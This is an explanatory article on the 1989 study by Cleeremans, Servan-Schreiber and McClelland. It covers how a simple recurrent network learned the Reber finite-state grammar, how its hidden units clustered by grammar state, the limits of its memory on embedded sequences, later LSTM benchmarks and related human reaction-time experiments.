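# Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989): finite-state automata and simple recurrent networks

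## The network, the grammar and the question in 1989

*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) describes a very small neural network trained at Carnegie Mellon University to predict the next letter in strings produced by a simple, fully specified grammar. The trained network distinguished grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones without a mistake. The activity of its three hidden units, which sit between input and output, fell into groups matching the states of the grammar. However, the network tended to lose information about early letters that mattered only much later in the string.

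### Connectionism and its critics

The network belongs to connectionism, a tradition that models thinking with many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the activity it receives and passes on a value that depends on the sum, so the network's behaviour depends on its weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way of setting these weights. Their method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should represent. Training pushes them towards whatever encoding of the input helps produce the right output, and in that sense the network forms its own internal representations. James McClelland, the third author of the 1989 paper, was one of the leaders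 of connectionism and had edited its founding volumes with Rumelhart.

The best-known attack came in 1988 from a philosopher and a psychologist, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They granted that networks could learn and could compute a surprising amount, but objected that a network's representations have no parts. In an ordinary symbol-processing computer, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part, and a single rule that derives P from anything of the form "P and Q" covers every case, however complicated P and Q are. In the sort of network they had in mind, one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for "A". The first node has no parts, even though the label a researcher gives it does, and it excites the second because a connection happens to join them.

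They thought this mattered for a theory of the mind mainly because of what they called systematicity. A native speaker of English who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. This is to be expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but if each thought is a separate node, it is a coincidence that needs explaining.

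Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity. People seem able, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which calls for a machine whose memory can grow while its program stays the same. A Turing machine, the idealised computer with a tape, can be given more tape, but adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine itself. Rumelhart and McClelland had already replied to arguments of this type that people are bad at deeply nested sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such failures reflect limited memory rather than limited knowledge, since nobody struggles with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". They left connectionists the fallback of treating networks as the hardware on which a symbol-processing mind runs. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found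 it unclear whether the models offered in reply had met the challenge.

One difficulty in settling this argument by experiment is that nobody knows which internal states a person passes through in understanding a sentence, so there is nothing to compare a network's states with. With a small artificial grammar, the experimenter knows every state in advance and which letter leads from each state to the next. The experimenter can then check whether the network behaves as the grammar requires and, separately, whether anything in its hidden units corresponds to the grammar's states.

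Success on such a test would show that a network can acquire rule-governed behaviour from examples alone, but it would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. The states of a simple grammar have no parts either, and their productivity argument had grouped finite-state automata with connectionist machines as devices whose memory cannot grow. Cleeremans and colleagues do not cite Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it seems fairer to read the 1989 paper as work done during the dispute than as a reply to it.

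### Elman's network

A network that predicts letters needs to take account of the letters that came before. The usual solution at the time was a moving window, which presented a whole stretch of the sequence at once, with one bank of input units for the current item, another for the item before it, and so on. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, criticized this way of handling time in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He objected that the window needs a buffer to collect the input, and that its width sets a rigid limit on how long a pattern can be. More seriously, it does not separate a pattern from its position. The sequences 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same run of three ones, but to a network with nine input units they are largely different inputs, since only one of the active units is the same. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland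 (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, a longer account of the same research, added that a window wastes units, because most of them go unused until the longest sequence appears.

Elman instead gave the network access to its own previous state. Michael Jordan had already built a network in 1986 that fed its *output* back as input. Elman fed back the hidden pattern, which is the list of activation values over the hidden units at one moment. The result was the simple recurrent network (SRN), which the 1989 experiment used.

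1. At the start of a string, the program sets the context units, which hold the network's memory, to a neutral value of 0.5. It then presents a begin symbol, B.
2. The current symbol and the context units together activate the hidden units.
3. The hidden units activate the output units, one for each symbol that might come next.
4. The program compares this prediction with the letter that actually follows, and backpropagation adjusts the weights.
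5. The program copies the hidden pattern into the context units, value for value.
6. The next letter goes in, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In symbols, with x(t) for the input at step t, h(t) for the hidden pattern and y(t) for the output:

h(t) = s(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

y(t) = s(V h(t) + c)

Here W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are constants that training also adjusts, and s is the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The context units hold h(t−1). With six input units, three context units, three hidden units and six outputs, the network has 45 trainable connections. *The Simple Recurrent Network*, a handbook chapter from Stanford, treats the copying as a conceptual convenience, because one could equally draw the hidden units as connected to themselves with a delay of one step.

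What makes the SRN *simple* is its training. Take one weight u in the table U, running from context unit j to hidden unit i. Changing u alters the input to hidden unit i directly, in proportion to the context value h_j(t−1). It also has an indirect effect, because u helped to produce the previous hidden pattern in the first place. The full derivative of the input to unit i therefore has two pieces:

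h_j(t−1) + Σ_k U_ik ∂h_k(t−1)/∂u

The SRN keeps the direct piece and drops the sum. It treats the context like any other input and sends the error no further back. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland state explicitly that their procedure does not use backpropagation through time. That method records the past steps, treats the network as a stack of copies, one for each step, and sends the error back through the whole stack.

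The saving in computation makes long-range dependencies harder to learn. Suppose that the first letter of a string matters only for predicting the seventh. Backpropagation through time can carry the error at the end back to the step where the first letter came in, and strengthen the weights that preserve a trace of it. In an SRN, the error goes back only as far as the context pattern from the previous step. Training can use a trace of the first letter if one happens to survive in that pattern, but if none does, the error does not push the weights toward preserving one.

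Elman's experiments suggested that this procedure could find a good deal of structure with little computation. In one, the sequence consisted of three consonants in random order, each followed by a fixed run of vowels: *ba*, *dii* or *guuu*. The trained network made large errors on the consonants, which were unpredictable, and small ones on the vowels, and it had also learned how many vowels followed each consonant. In another, Elman presented about 27,000 words, in sentences of two or three words, to a network with 150 hidden units. The code for each word contained no information about its meaning or part of speech. After six passes through the material, the average hidden patterns for the 29 words formed separate groups for nouns and verbs, and the nouns were further divided into animate and inanimate. This was suggestive, but "noun" and "animate" are a linguist's categories, and there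 was no exact list of the states the network should have been in. The Carnegie Mellon group chose a task for which such a list exists.

### The Reber grammar

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state. An SRN is similar, because in the first equation above the old hidden pattern and the current input determine the new hidden pattern. But an automaton is in exactly one of its states at any moment, while each hidden unit in an SRN can take any value between 0 and 1.

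A finite-state grammar is a finite-state automaton used to produce strings. Its states are nodes, and lettered arcs lead from one node to another. The 1989 paper uses a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in the 1960s to study what he called implicit learning. Volunteers memorised arbitrary-looking strings and were told only afterwards that the strings followed rules. They could then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical better than chance, although they could say little about the rules.

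| From node | Letter | To node | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T | 1 | S or X |
| 0 (start) | P | 2 | T or V |
| 1 | S | 1 | S or X |
| 1 | X | 3 | X or S |
| 2 | T | 2 | T or V |
| 2 | V | 4 | P or V |
| 3 | X | 2 | T or V |
| 3 | S | 5 | End |
| 4 | P | 3 | X or S |
| 4 | V | 5 | End |

A string is the sequence of letters on a path of arcs from node 0 to node 5. TXS comes from taking T to node 1, X to node 3 and S to node 5. PTVV comes from taking P to node 2, T around the loop back to node 2, V to node 4 and V to node 5. Because of its loops, the grammar allows infinitely many strings, with no maximum length. Of these, 43 have three to eight letters.

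Each of the five letters labels two of the grammar's ten arcs, and what can follow the letter differs between the two. After an X the string may be at node 3, where X or S comes next, or at node 2, where T or V does. A network given only the current letter could do no better than predict all four. To predict correctly throughout a string, the network must also distinguish nodes that allow the same next letters. Nodes 1 and 3 both allow X or S, but an X from node 1 leads to node 3 and an X from node 3 leads to node 2, so a machine that merged the two nodes would make errors one letter later.

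The grammar is a mild test of memory, though. In the table, the last two symbols, counting the begin symbol, always determine the node. For example, TX and SX lead to node 3, while XX and PX lead to node 2. A moving window two letters wide would therefore have been enough to identify the node. The grammar is a good test of whether a network will form something like nodes without being told about them. To test longer memory, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland had to devise harder material.

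### Reading the hidden units

Three numbers between 0 and 1 mean little by themselves, so the authors used hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups similar patterns on the same branch of a tree. They measured similarity by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points.

An invented example with two hidden units shows the procedure. Suppose the network has just read each of four opening sequences, and its hidden patterns are these:

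| Letters read so far | Hidden pattern | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| TX | (0.1, 0.2) | 3 |
| TSX | (0.2, 0.2) | 3 |
| PT | (0.8, 0.9) | 2 |
| TXX | (0.8, 0.7) | 2 |

The patterns for TX and TSX are closest, at a distance of 0.1, so they join first. PT and TXX join next, at 0.2. The two pairs are about 0.89 apart on average and join only at the top of the tree. TXX ends in the same letter as TX and TSX but is grouped with PT, so in this made-up case the hidden units reflect the node rather than the letter. The method produces a tree from any set of patterns, even random ones, so the evidence is which sequences share a branch and how far apart the branches are.

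### From technical report to journal

The publication order is confusing because the work circulated in reports before it reached the journals. Elman issued "Finding Structure in Time" as a technical report in 1988, but *Cognitive Science* did not publish it until 1990, a year after the paper that built on it. The Carnegie Mellon group also issued a report in 1988 and presented the research at the NIPS conference on neural networks in Denver at the end of that year. The group's ten-page paper examined Elman's architecture, and Elman communicated it to *Neural Computation*, then in its first volume. The journal received the paper on 6 March 1989 and accepted it on 20 April.

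A longer technical report, *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1989), followed in July. In the fullest version, a 1991 article in *Machine Learning*, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues reused parts of the conference and journal papers, added a detailed analysis of learning, and proposed the name "graded state machine". The versions do not always describe the same runs. For the three-unit network, the journal paper gives 60,000 training strings and the July report gives 200,000.

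## Learning the grammar and finding its states in the hidden units

### Training on random strings

Cleeremans and colleagues trained the network only on strings that followed the Reber grammar. Each of the five letters had its own input and output unit. A sixth input unit stood for the begin symbol, and a sixth output unit stood for the end of the string. A program generated each of the 60,000 training strings by starting at node 0 and choosing between the two available arcs with equal probability until it reached node 5. The strings had 3 to 30 letters, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3.3.

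No network can predict these strings perfectly, because the arcs are chosen at random. After an initial T, half the strings continue with S and half with X, so the network gets contradictory examples of the next letter. It predicts best by partly activating the output units for S and X, and a short calculation gives the exact level.

Take one output unit in one situation. Let p be the probability that the unit's letter comes next, and let a be the unit's activation. With probability p the target is 1 and the squared error is (1 − a)². Otherwise the target is 0 and the squared error is a². The average error is therefore:

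p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

The derivative with respect to a is 2a − 2p, so the error is smallest when a = p. For a letter with a probability of 0.5, an activation of 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25, while an activation of 0 or 1 gives 0.5.

An ideally trained network would therefore output 0.5 for each of two legal letters, 0 for every illegal one, and 1 for the end symbol at node 5. Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 would separate legal symbols from illegal ones. Cleeremans and colleagues counted a symbol as predicted if its output unit was above 0.3. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, who published the calculation in 1991, explained that they had not set the threshold closer to 0.5 because correct units sometimes fell as low as 0.3. They attributed this to momentum, a feature of their training procedure that carries part of each weight change over into the next.

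So they had partly fitted the threshold to the network, but its exact value does not seem to have mattered much. In the four processing steps they printed for a three-unit network, the weakest legal symbol had an activation of 0.37 and the strongest illegal one 0.07.

Fahlman, in *The Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Architecture*, described the figure of 60,000 strings as the best result obtained, not an average over several runs. It is unclear how often a three-unit network learned the grammar or how long it usually took.

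### Three tests

The test that looks hardest used 70,000 random strings. After the begin symbol, a program randomly drew one of the five letters or the end symbol, and continued as long as the network had predicted each symbol drawn. The network accepted a string if it had predicted every symbol up to and including the end symbol, and rejected it at the first symbol it had not predicted. About 210 of the strings (0.3%) were grammatical. The network accepted all of these and rejected the rest.

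Most of the rejections were easy. Until a string reaches node 5, four of the six symbols are illegal at every step. If all six are equally likely, two thirds of random strings fail at the first letter and eight ninths have failed by the second. The network could reject these strings without learning much of the grammar's structure.

Most of the test strings can be classified correctly without remembering earlier letters. A machine that remembers only the current letter, and allows after it whatever can follow that letter anywhere in the grammar, would accept one random string in 27, or 3.7%, if all symbols were equally likely. The true proportion of grammatical strings is about 0.2%, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also found in a larger test with 130,000 strings. This machine would therefore classify about 96.5% of the strings correctly. The remaining 3.5%, about 2,400 of the 70,000,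 break the grammar in ways that only a machine with some memory of earlier letters can detect. The network rejected those as well, which is much better evidence that it learned the grammar than its total score.

In another test, the network accepted all 20,000 strings generated from the grammar. A network that predicted too few letters would fail this test, but one with every output unit always above 0.3 would pass. The test on random strings rules out the latter.

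Finally, the authors constructed grammatical strings of more than 100 letters. One that they later printed has a long run of S's, many trips around the loop V, P, X, a long run of T's, and more trips around the loop. At every step the network predicted all and only the legal symbols. These strings do not require a longer memory than short ones, but they give small inaccuracies in the hidden pattern more steps in which to build up. Evidently the inaccuracies did not grow large enough to make the network lose its place, even in strings more than three times as long as any in training.

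### One string, step by step

The 1991 article gives the activation of every unit for the opening of the string TXXVV. The same numbers appeared in the July 1989 report by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, so they may come from that report's longer training run rather than the one in the journal paper. The set-up also differed in small ways, such as starting the context units at 0 instead of 0.5.

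| Symbol just read | Node reached | Hidden pattern | Predicted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | (.01, .00, .10) | T (.53), P (.38) |
| T | 1 | (.84, .00, .28) | X (.56), S (.39) |
| X | 3 | (.74, .00, .93) | S (.44), X (.37) |
| X | 2 | (.06, .09, .99) | V (.55), T (.50) |

When the network receives X twice in a row, it predicts S or X after the first and T or V after the second, as the grammar requires. The Euclidean distance between the two hidden patterns is about .69, nearly all of it due to the first hidden unit, whose activation drops from .74 to .06. The input was the same both times, so the context units must have caused the difference.

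Nodes 1 and 3 are a harder case because both allow S and X. A network that encoded only the possible next letters could use one hidden pattern for both nodes. Here the patterns are about .66 apart, mostly in the third hidden unit, which is at .28 for node 1 and .93 for node 3. This distance alone does not prove that the network distinguishes the nodes, because the current letter also differs (T for node 1, X for node 3) and the third unit might reflect only that letter. The letter cannot be held constant, since only T and S lead to node 1 and only X and P lead to node 3.

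The next step is more convincing. The pattern for node 1 becomes the context for the first X, and the pattern for node 3 becomes the context for the second. The same letter takes the network to node 3 in the first context and to node 2 in the second. Whatever causes the difference between the patterns, the network uses it where the grammar requires nodes 1 and 3 to be separate.

This is also how the network behaves like an automaton. The context units supply something close to the current node, the input units supply the letter, and the weights turn the two into a hidden pattern for the next node. The network has no stack or other separate store for tracking its position in the grammar.

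### The cluster tree

Cleeremans and colleagues recorded the hidden pattern after each letter in a small random set of grammatical strings, then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis of the patterns. The patterns grouped by node, whatever the current letter was. The branch for node 5, for example, includes both PVV and TXS. These strings end in different letters, but only the end symbol can follow either of them. The V that leads to node 4 is on a different branch, although it activates the same input unit as the V that leads to node 5.

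This rules out that the hidden units mainly record the current letter. It is weaker evidence on whether they record the node or only the prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues describe the groups in both ways, and for most of the grammar the two descriptions are equivalent, because nodes 0, 2, 4 and 5 each allow a different set of next symbols. Only nodes 1 and 3, which allow the same next symbols, can separate the two descriptions. The trace therefore usefully supplements the tree by showing that the network needs and uses the distinction between those two nodes.

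Each node's branch divided further according to the path taken to reach the node. At node 5, patterns for strings ending in VV, PS and SXS sat on separate smaller branches. These distinctions don't help with prediction, since the string is over in every case, and a true automaton would be in the same state after all of them.

An automaton for the grammar is in node 1 after T, TS or TSS, and moves to node 3 if the next letter is X. The network's hidden units have a slightly different pattern of activation for each of these strings, both before and after the X. Since the patterns for the same node are close together, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland regarded the network as an approximation to the automaton.

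They attributed the finer divisions to the recurrent connections, which carry over some trace of earlier letters, rather than to learning. Keeping a record of the path does not reduce the error on this task, so backpropagation does not train the network to keep one. Untrained networks also carry these traces, a fact that later became central to a dispute about the clusters. A network can still use the traces when the strings have a maximum length.

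### Networks with spare hidden units

The match between hidden patterns and nodes depended on the size of the network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also trained a network with 15 hidden units on the same task. It reached the same standard of performance after only 20,000 strings, but in its cluster tree, which they drew after 200,000 strings, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The patterns for nodes 1, 2 and 3 were in separate clusters according to the arc by which the network had arrived. At node 2, for instance, the patterns differed according to whether the last letter was P, T or X, even though T or V comes next in each case.

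Even "two nodes out of five" overstates the evidence that this network represented nodes. Only one arc leads to node 4, so its patterns could not have been divided by arc. The other four nodes each have several arcs leading to them, and the network had a common cluster for just one of these, node 5, where the end of the string is certain. Its hidden patterns corresponded more closely to the grammar's arcs than to its nodes.

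The authors acknowledged this. They note in the journal paper's abstract that a perfect recogniser does not need patterns that correspond to nodes, and in the longer versions they call the close match in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule". *The Simple Recurrent Network* summarises the main result as training having produced essentially one hidden pattern per node, regardless of the letters leading to it. That is a fair description of the three-unit network but not of the larger one.

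Small networks could also have the opposite problem. With some starting weights and training sequences, networks with three hidden units developed almost identical patterns for nodes 1 and 3, so they could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second. The way an SRN learns probably contributes to this. Nodes 1 and 3 require the same prediction, which encourages similar hidden patterns. The error caused by merging them does not appear until one letter later, and the SRN does not send it back to the step where the merger took place.

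A network with this fault cannot pass the tests, so a network that handles every string correctly must have different hidden patterns for nodes 1 and 3. But it could still use any number of patterns for a *single* node, so nobody could tell the three-unit network from the 15-unit one by the test results alone.

In a sense the larger network still works like an automaton, but with more states than necessary. Merging the redundant states would give back the nodes of the grammar. Casey (1996), cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that some finite-state automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to correspond with that automaton. The 15-unit network can probably be reconciled with this theorem by counting several clusters as one state. But a researcher who looked only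 at the clusters, without knowing the grammar, would see more states than the task requires.

Later work on other kinds of network suggests that the gap between behaviour and representation can be far wider. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a given task with minimum error. In many of these solutions, the hidden patterns can be almost anything. For example, they arranged the patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on the training data. Robustness to noise in the weights forced the hidden patterns to reflect the task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input did not.

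Their networks have no context units, and their theory requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The three-unit network, with six outputs, is too narrow for the theory to apply. This fits the 1989 explanation that a shortage of hidden units forced the match with the grammar's nodes.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a more precise way to state the difference between the two SRNs. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the right answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Two networks can therefore be functionally similar but not representationally similar if they keep different information that the task does not need.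 In the Reber grammar, the arc by which the network reached a node is information of this sort.

By this standard, the three-unit and 15-unit networks differ partly in degree, because the smaller network also kept faint traces of the path. Almudévar and Ortega stress that representations may look different under a limited method and identical under a more powerful one. Cluster analysis is fairly limited. It emphasizes large distances, so a small difference that the network could still use may appear as a minor branch.

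Cleeremans and colleagues wrote that hidden patterns correspond to nodes "only when resources are severely constrained". This now looks too strong as a general rule. Even what counts as scarce depends on the architecture. Fahlman's network, which adds hidden units one at a time as needed, learned the Reber grammar with two hidden units in nine runs out of ten.

There is also evidence that states can merge when a network has plenty of hidden units. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to indicate whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, a task for which two states are enough. Partway through training, the network had a separate state for each training sequence, but the states then merged until a finite automaton remained. In all 103,460 pairs of hidden patterns that merged, the two patterns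 agreed on every possible future output.

Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation is that when two nearby patterns require the same outputs, moving them together can be the fastest way to reduce the error. This requires enough data and small initial weights. Their theory also predicts that patterns for short sequences may fail to merge even when those for longer ones do, which would leave the network with redundant states much like those of the 15-unit SRN.

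## How far back the network could remember

### Strings with a maximum length

The traces of earlier letters in the hidden patterns become useful when the strings have a maximum length. With a limit of eight letters, either P or V can follow TSSXXV, since TSSXXVPS and TSSXXVV both fit. Only V can follow TSSSXXV, because ending in PS would make nine letters. Both sequences end in the same five letters, SSXXV, so a moving window would have to be six letters wide to tell them apart.

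Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 legal strings of three to eight letters. After TSSXXV, it activated P to .54 and V to .48. After TSSSXXV, it activated V to .97 and P to .02. However, the training set included both openings, so the network might have memorised what follows them.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore tested the network on the 22 strings it had not seen, which required 165 predictions. The network predicted an illegal letter in 10 cases and missed one of two legal letters in 10 others. The other 88% of its predictions were entirely right. The standard was strict, since any illegal letter with an activation above 0.05 counted as an error. The researchers do not say how many of the errors involved length and how many involved the grammar itself.

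### Letters, arcs and paths

The network became sensitive to earlier letters in three overlapping phases, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues illustrated with 12 strings from a simplified grammar. At first the network learned only which letters can follow each letter. After 100 passes through the strings, its output was almost the same for an early S as for a final S, even though only the end symbol can follow a final S.

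The context units copy the hidden pattern, which keeps changing while the network learns about the letters. Adjustments to the weights from the context units therefore soon go out of date and cancel each other out. Once each letter produces a stable hidden pattern, the context units reliably indicate the previous letter. The network can then learn to distinguish two arcs with the same letter, which it did by about the 700th pass. Finally, it learned to use the smaller differences left by letters further back.

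In the 1991 article, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tracked this process with a regression analysis. They trained a 15-unit network on all 43 strings and tested it every 50 passes. They calculated how likely each letter was to come next, given the last letter, the last two letters, and so on up to six. Before training, the overall frequency of each letter explained the network's outputs best. After 50 and 100 passes, probabilities based on one letter fitted best, followed by those based on two and three letters, then four and five. The fit for six letters was still rising when training ended after 1,000 passes. These sets of probabilities overlap a good deal, so a good fit for five letters does not by itself show that the network used all five. The order in which the curves rose is better evidence.

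### Why early letters are lost

The length limit affects predictions at several points in a string, so keeping track of the path helps the network at each of them. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues contrasted this with two strings, PSSSP and TSSST, in which the last letter depends on the first but the predictions in between are identical. The network can predict the last letter correctly only if its hidden pattern after the third S differs between the two strings. The input at that point is the same in both, so the difference has to come from the context units, and therefore from the hidden patterns one step earlier, and so on back to the first letter.

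Even without training, the difference tends to shrink. Take a single hidden unit with activation h and a weight u from its own context unit. If d(t) is a small difference between the unit's activations in the two strings, and both receive the same letter, then approximately:

d(t) = u h(1 − h) d(t−1)

Since h(1 − h) is at most 1/4 and the largest weight at the start of training is 0.5, the difference initially becomes at least eight times smaller at every step. With more hidden units, the difference can last longer. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues repeatedly presented the same letter to untrained networks, the hidden pattern settled, to two decimal places, after an average of three steps with three hidden units and eight steps with 15.

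Training can make this worse. The two strings require the same prediction after each of the first two S's, so backpropagation makes their hidden patterns more similar, as it may have done with nodes 1 and 3. This can erase the trace of the first letter before the network has learned to use it, and the SRN's one-step learning rule does not prevent that. When the trace is erased, the total error falls and then rises sharply.

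The problem can be overcome for short gaps. A network with 15 hidden units learned PSSSP and TSSST after about 10,000 passes, though the error barely changed during most of them. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland then tried networks with 7, 15, 30 and 120 hidden units on gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 12 letters. Extra units helped, especially with the longer gaps, but training time grew exponentially with the length of the gap for every network size.

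### Embedded sequences

Natural language has many dependencies of this type. In "The dogs that chased the cat are playful", the verb "are" depends on "dogs", several words earlier. Cleeremans and colleagues imitated such dependencies with a larger grammar. Each string begins with T or P, continues with a string from a copy of the Reber grammar, and ends with the same letter it began with. The middle letters form an *embedded sequence*, a stretch between two letters that depend on each other.

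When every arc had a probability of 0.5, the embedded sequence contained no information about the first letter. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted T and P about equally at the end, whatever the first letter had been.

The authors then made some arcs slightly more likely after an initial T and others after an initial P. Retaining the first letter now immediately helped the network predict the letters inside the embedded sequence. They tested the new network on unbiased strings, so it could not infer the first letter from the statistics of the test. They counted a final letter as predicted if its unit accounted for more than 60% of the total output activation. Accuracy was very high for short embedded sequences and fell to chance at seven letters.

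Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran both experiments again for the 1991 article, with rather different results:

| Version | Arcs in training | Mean string length | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Equal | 7 | – | – | Both letters about equally |
| 1989 | Biased | 7 | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| 1991 | Equal | 6.5 | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| 1991 | Biased | 5.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

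The network with equal probabilities did better in 1991 than the *biased* network had done in 1989. One likely reason is that it was trained on 900,000 strings, or nearly six million letters, about two and a half times as many as in 1989.

The strings were also easier because the 1991 grammar left out the S and T loops, which produce the long runs of one letter that make hidden patterns converge. Without the loops, five eighths of the unbiased strings contain one of three embedded sequences (TXS, PVV or PVPS). A network could therefore score well over 60% by retaining the first letter across three or four others. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for sequences of those lengths and declined for longer ones.

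The perfect score after biased training is harder to interpret because the bias also shortened the training strings. The article's text gives the probability of the biased arcs as 0.8, but these arcs prolong the string, so that value would give an average of about 7.6 letters. The reported average of 5.8 fits a probability of 0.2. The biased network therefore had more practice with short gaps, which may explain some of its advantage. The 1989 comparison doesn't have this problem because its two training sets had the same mean length. Differences in starting weights could also account for some of the gap between the 1989 and 1991 results, since neither article reports repeated runs with different starting weights.

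Together, the experiments support the claim that a statistical bias helps the network remember. But the network can also carry information across an irrelevant sequence, at least over short distances, as it did in 1991.

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland argued that natural language usually supplies the bias the network needs, because the content of an embedded clause depends partly on the noun before it. "Itself" can follow the verb in a clause about one dog, while "each other" requires several, and a pack of dogs probably chases different things from a single dog. This is plausible, and the bias does not need to appear in every sentence. In the 1989 experiment, some embedded sequences were equally likely after T and P, but the network could still learn to remember the first letter through them because the embedded sequences differed as a group. However, the researchers did not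 measure how strongly real embedded clauses depend on the preceding noun, or train the network on any. Their argument shows how an SRN might handle language, but not that people handle it in the same way.

### Graded state machines

A finite-state automaton can handle the embedded grammar perfectly, but it needs two copies of every state in the middle, one for strings that began with T and one for strings that began with P. It would have to learn the same things separately for each copy. A more powerful machine could store the embedded grammar once as a subroutine and return to the right place afterwards.

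In the 1991 cluster tree, the SRN's hidden patterns for the same position in the embedded grammar were close together but not identical after T and after P. The position determined most of the pattern and the first letter changed it slightly, so the network could use much the same weights in both cases. This is why Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called the SRN a *graded state machine*, meaning a network whose states can differ by degrees.

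They also described such machines as "more powerful in interesting ways" than traditional automata. The experiments show that similar states can share what the network has learned. They do not show greater power in the usual sense of recognising languages that no finite automaton can, because a finite automaton can do every task in the article. The authors did not expect an SRN to learn even moderately complex recursive nesting unless the embedded material depended on what came before it.

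### The embedded Reber grammar as a benchmark

Engineers took up the embedded grammar as a test of memory in recurrent networks. Its best-known use is in the paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) that introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), later one of the most widely used recurrent networks. An LSTM memory cell adds new information to its old value instead of recomputing that value at each step. In the equation above, this makes the factor that multiplies the difference exactly 1, so the difference between T and P does not fade. Gates, units with their own trained weights, control what enters the cell and when its contents affect the rest of the network.

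Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used equal arc probabilities, 256 training strings and 256 different test strings. A run succeeded only if the network predicted every symbol in both sets correctly. LSTM failed in two of 150 runs and needed on average between 8,440 and 39,740 string presentations, depending on its settings. Fahlman's network succeeded in half its runs, after about 182,000 presentations. They took the result for Elman's network from the 1989 paper and listed it as a 0% success rate after more than 200,000 presentations.

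That zero has since become a general rule. Willamette University's course page *Reber Grammar* states without qualification that an Elman network cannot solve the embedded task. This is fair if "solve" means predicting every symbol in every string, a standard that the 1991 network, with 75% correct, would also have failed. But it would be misleading to conclude that the network remembers nothing across the gap.

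Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not regard the grammar as a real test of long memory, because the training set includes short strings from which a network can learn the dependency first. They included it partly because they wanted a task on which older methods would not fail completely. In a harder task, every sequence had a long gap filled with random distractor symbols. LSTM needed about 30,000 training sequences for a gap of 50 steps and 49,000 for a gap of 1,000, as long as the number of different distractors grew with the gap. By contrast, the SRN's training time had grown exponentially over gaps of 2 to 12.

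In *On the Importance of Sluggish State Memory for Learning Long Term Dependency*, Tepper, Shertil and Powell later trained the SRN under what look like better conditions, using backpropagation through time and 300,000 biased strings. But they kept the grammar's loops, and their test strings averaged 17.9 symbols. The SRN got 92.9% of the training strings entirely right, but only 50.9% of the 212 test strings that did not appear in training. A network that mastered the embedded grammar but always guessed the same final letter would get about half of the test strings right.

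An SRN variant whose context units also keep slowly fading averages of earlier activity reached 95.3%. Tepper and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not separate new test strings from those used in training. This applies especially to the 1991 result, because so many of its test strings came from the same few short sequences.

### Reaction times in people

The Carnegie Mellon group were also psychologists, and the SRN's limited memory gave them a prediction to test on people. In *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences* (Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), six volunteers each responded to 60,000 stimuli over 20 sessions. A dot appeared at one of six positions on a screen, and the volunteer pressed the matching key as fast as possible. A finite-state grammar determined the positions, except that a random position replaced the correct one 15% of the time. The volunteers believed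 the experiment was about practice and motor performance. If people learn the grammar, they should respond faster to the positions it allows.

Participants responded faster at grammatical positions, and the advantage grew with practice. To find out how much context participants used, Cleeremans and McClelland compared sequences that differed only in the item three steps back. The advantage for grammatical positions rose from about 11 milliseconds in the first eight sessions to 23 in the last eight. They found no effect for an item four steps back.

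A second experiment, with six new volunteers, used a grammar in which the last item depended on the first, with at least three irrelevant items in between. By the end of training, responses took 385 milliseconds when the last item matched the first and 388 when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant. The 1989 network failed in much the same way when the probabilities were equal, although a null result from six people is weak evidence that people cannot learn such a dependency.

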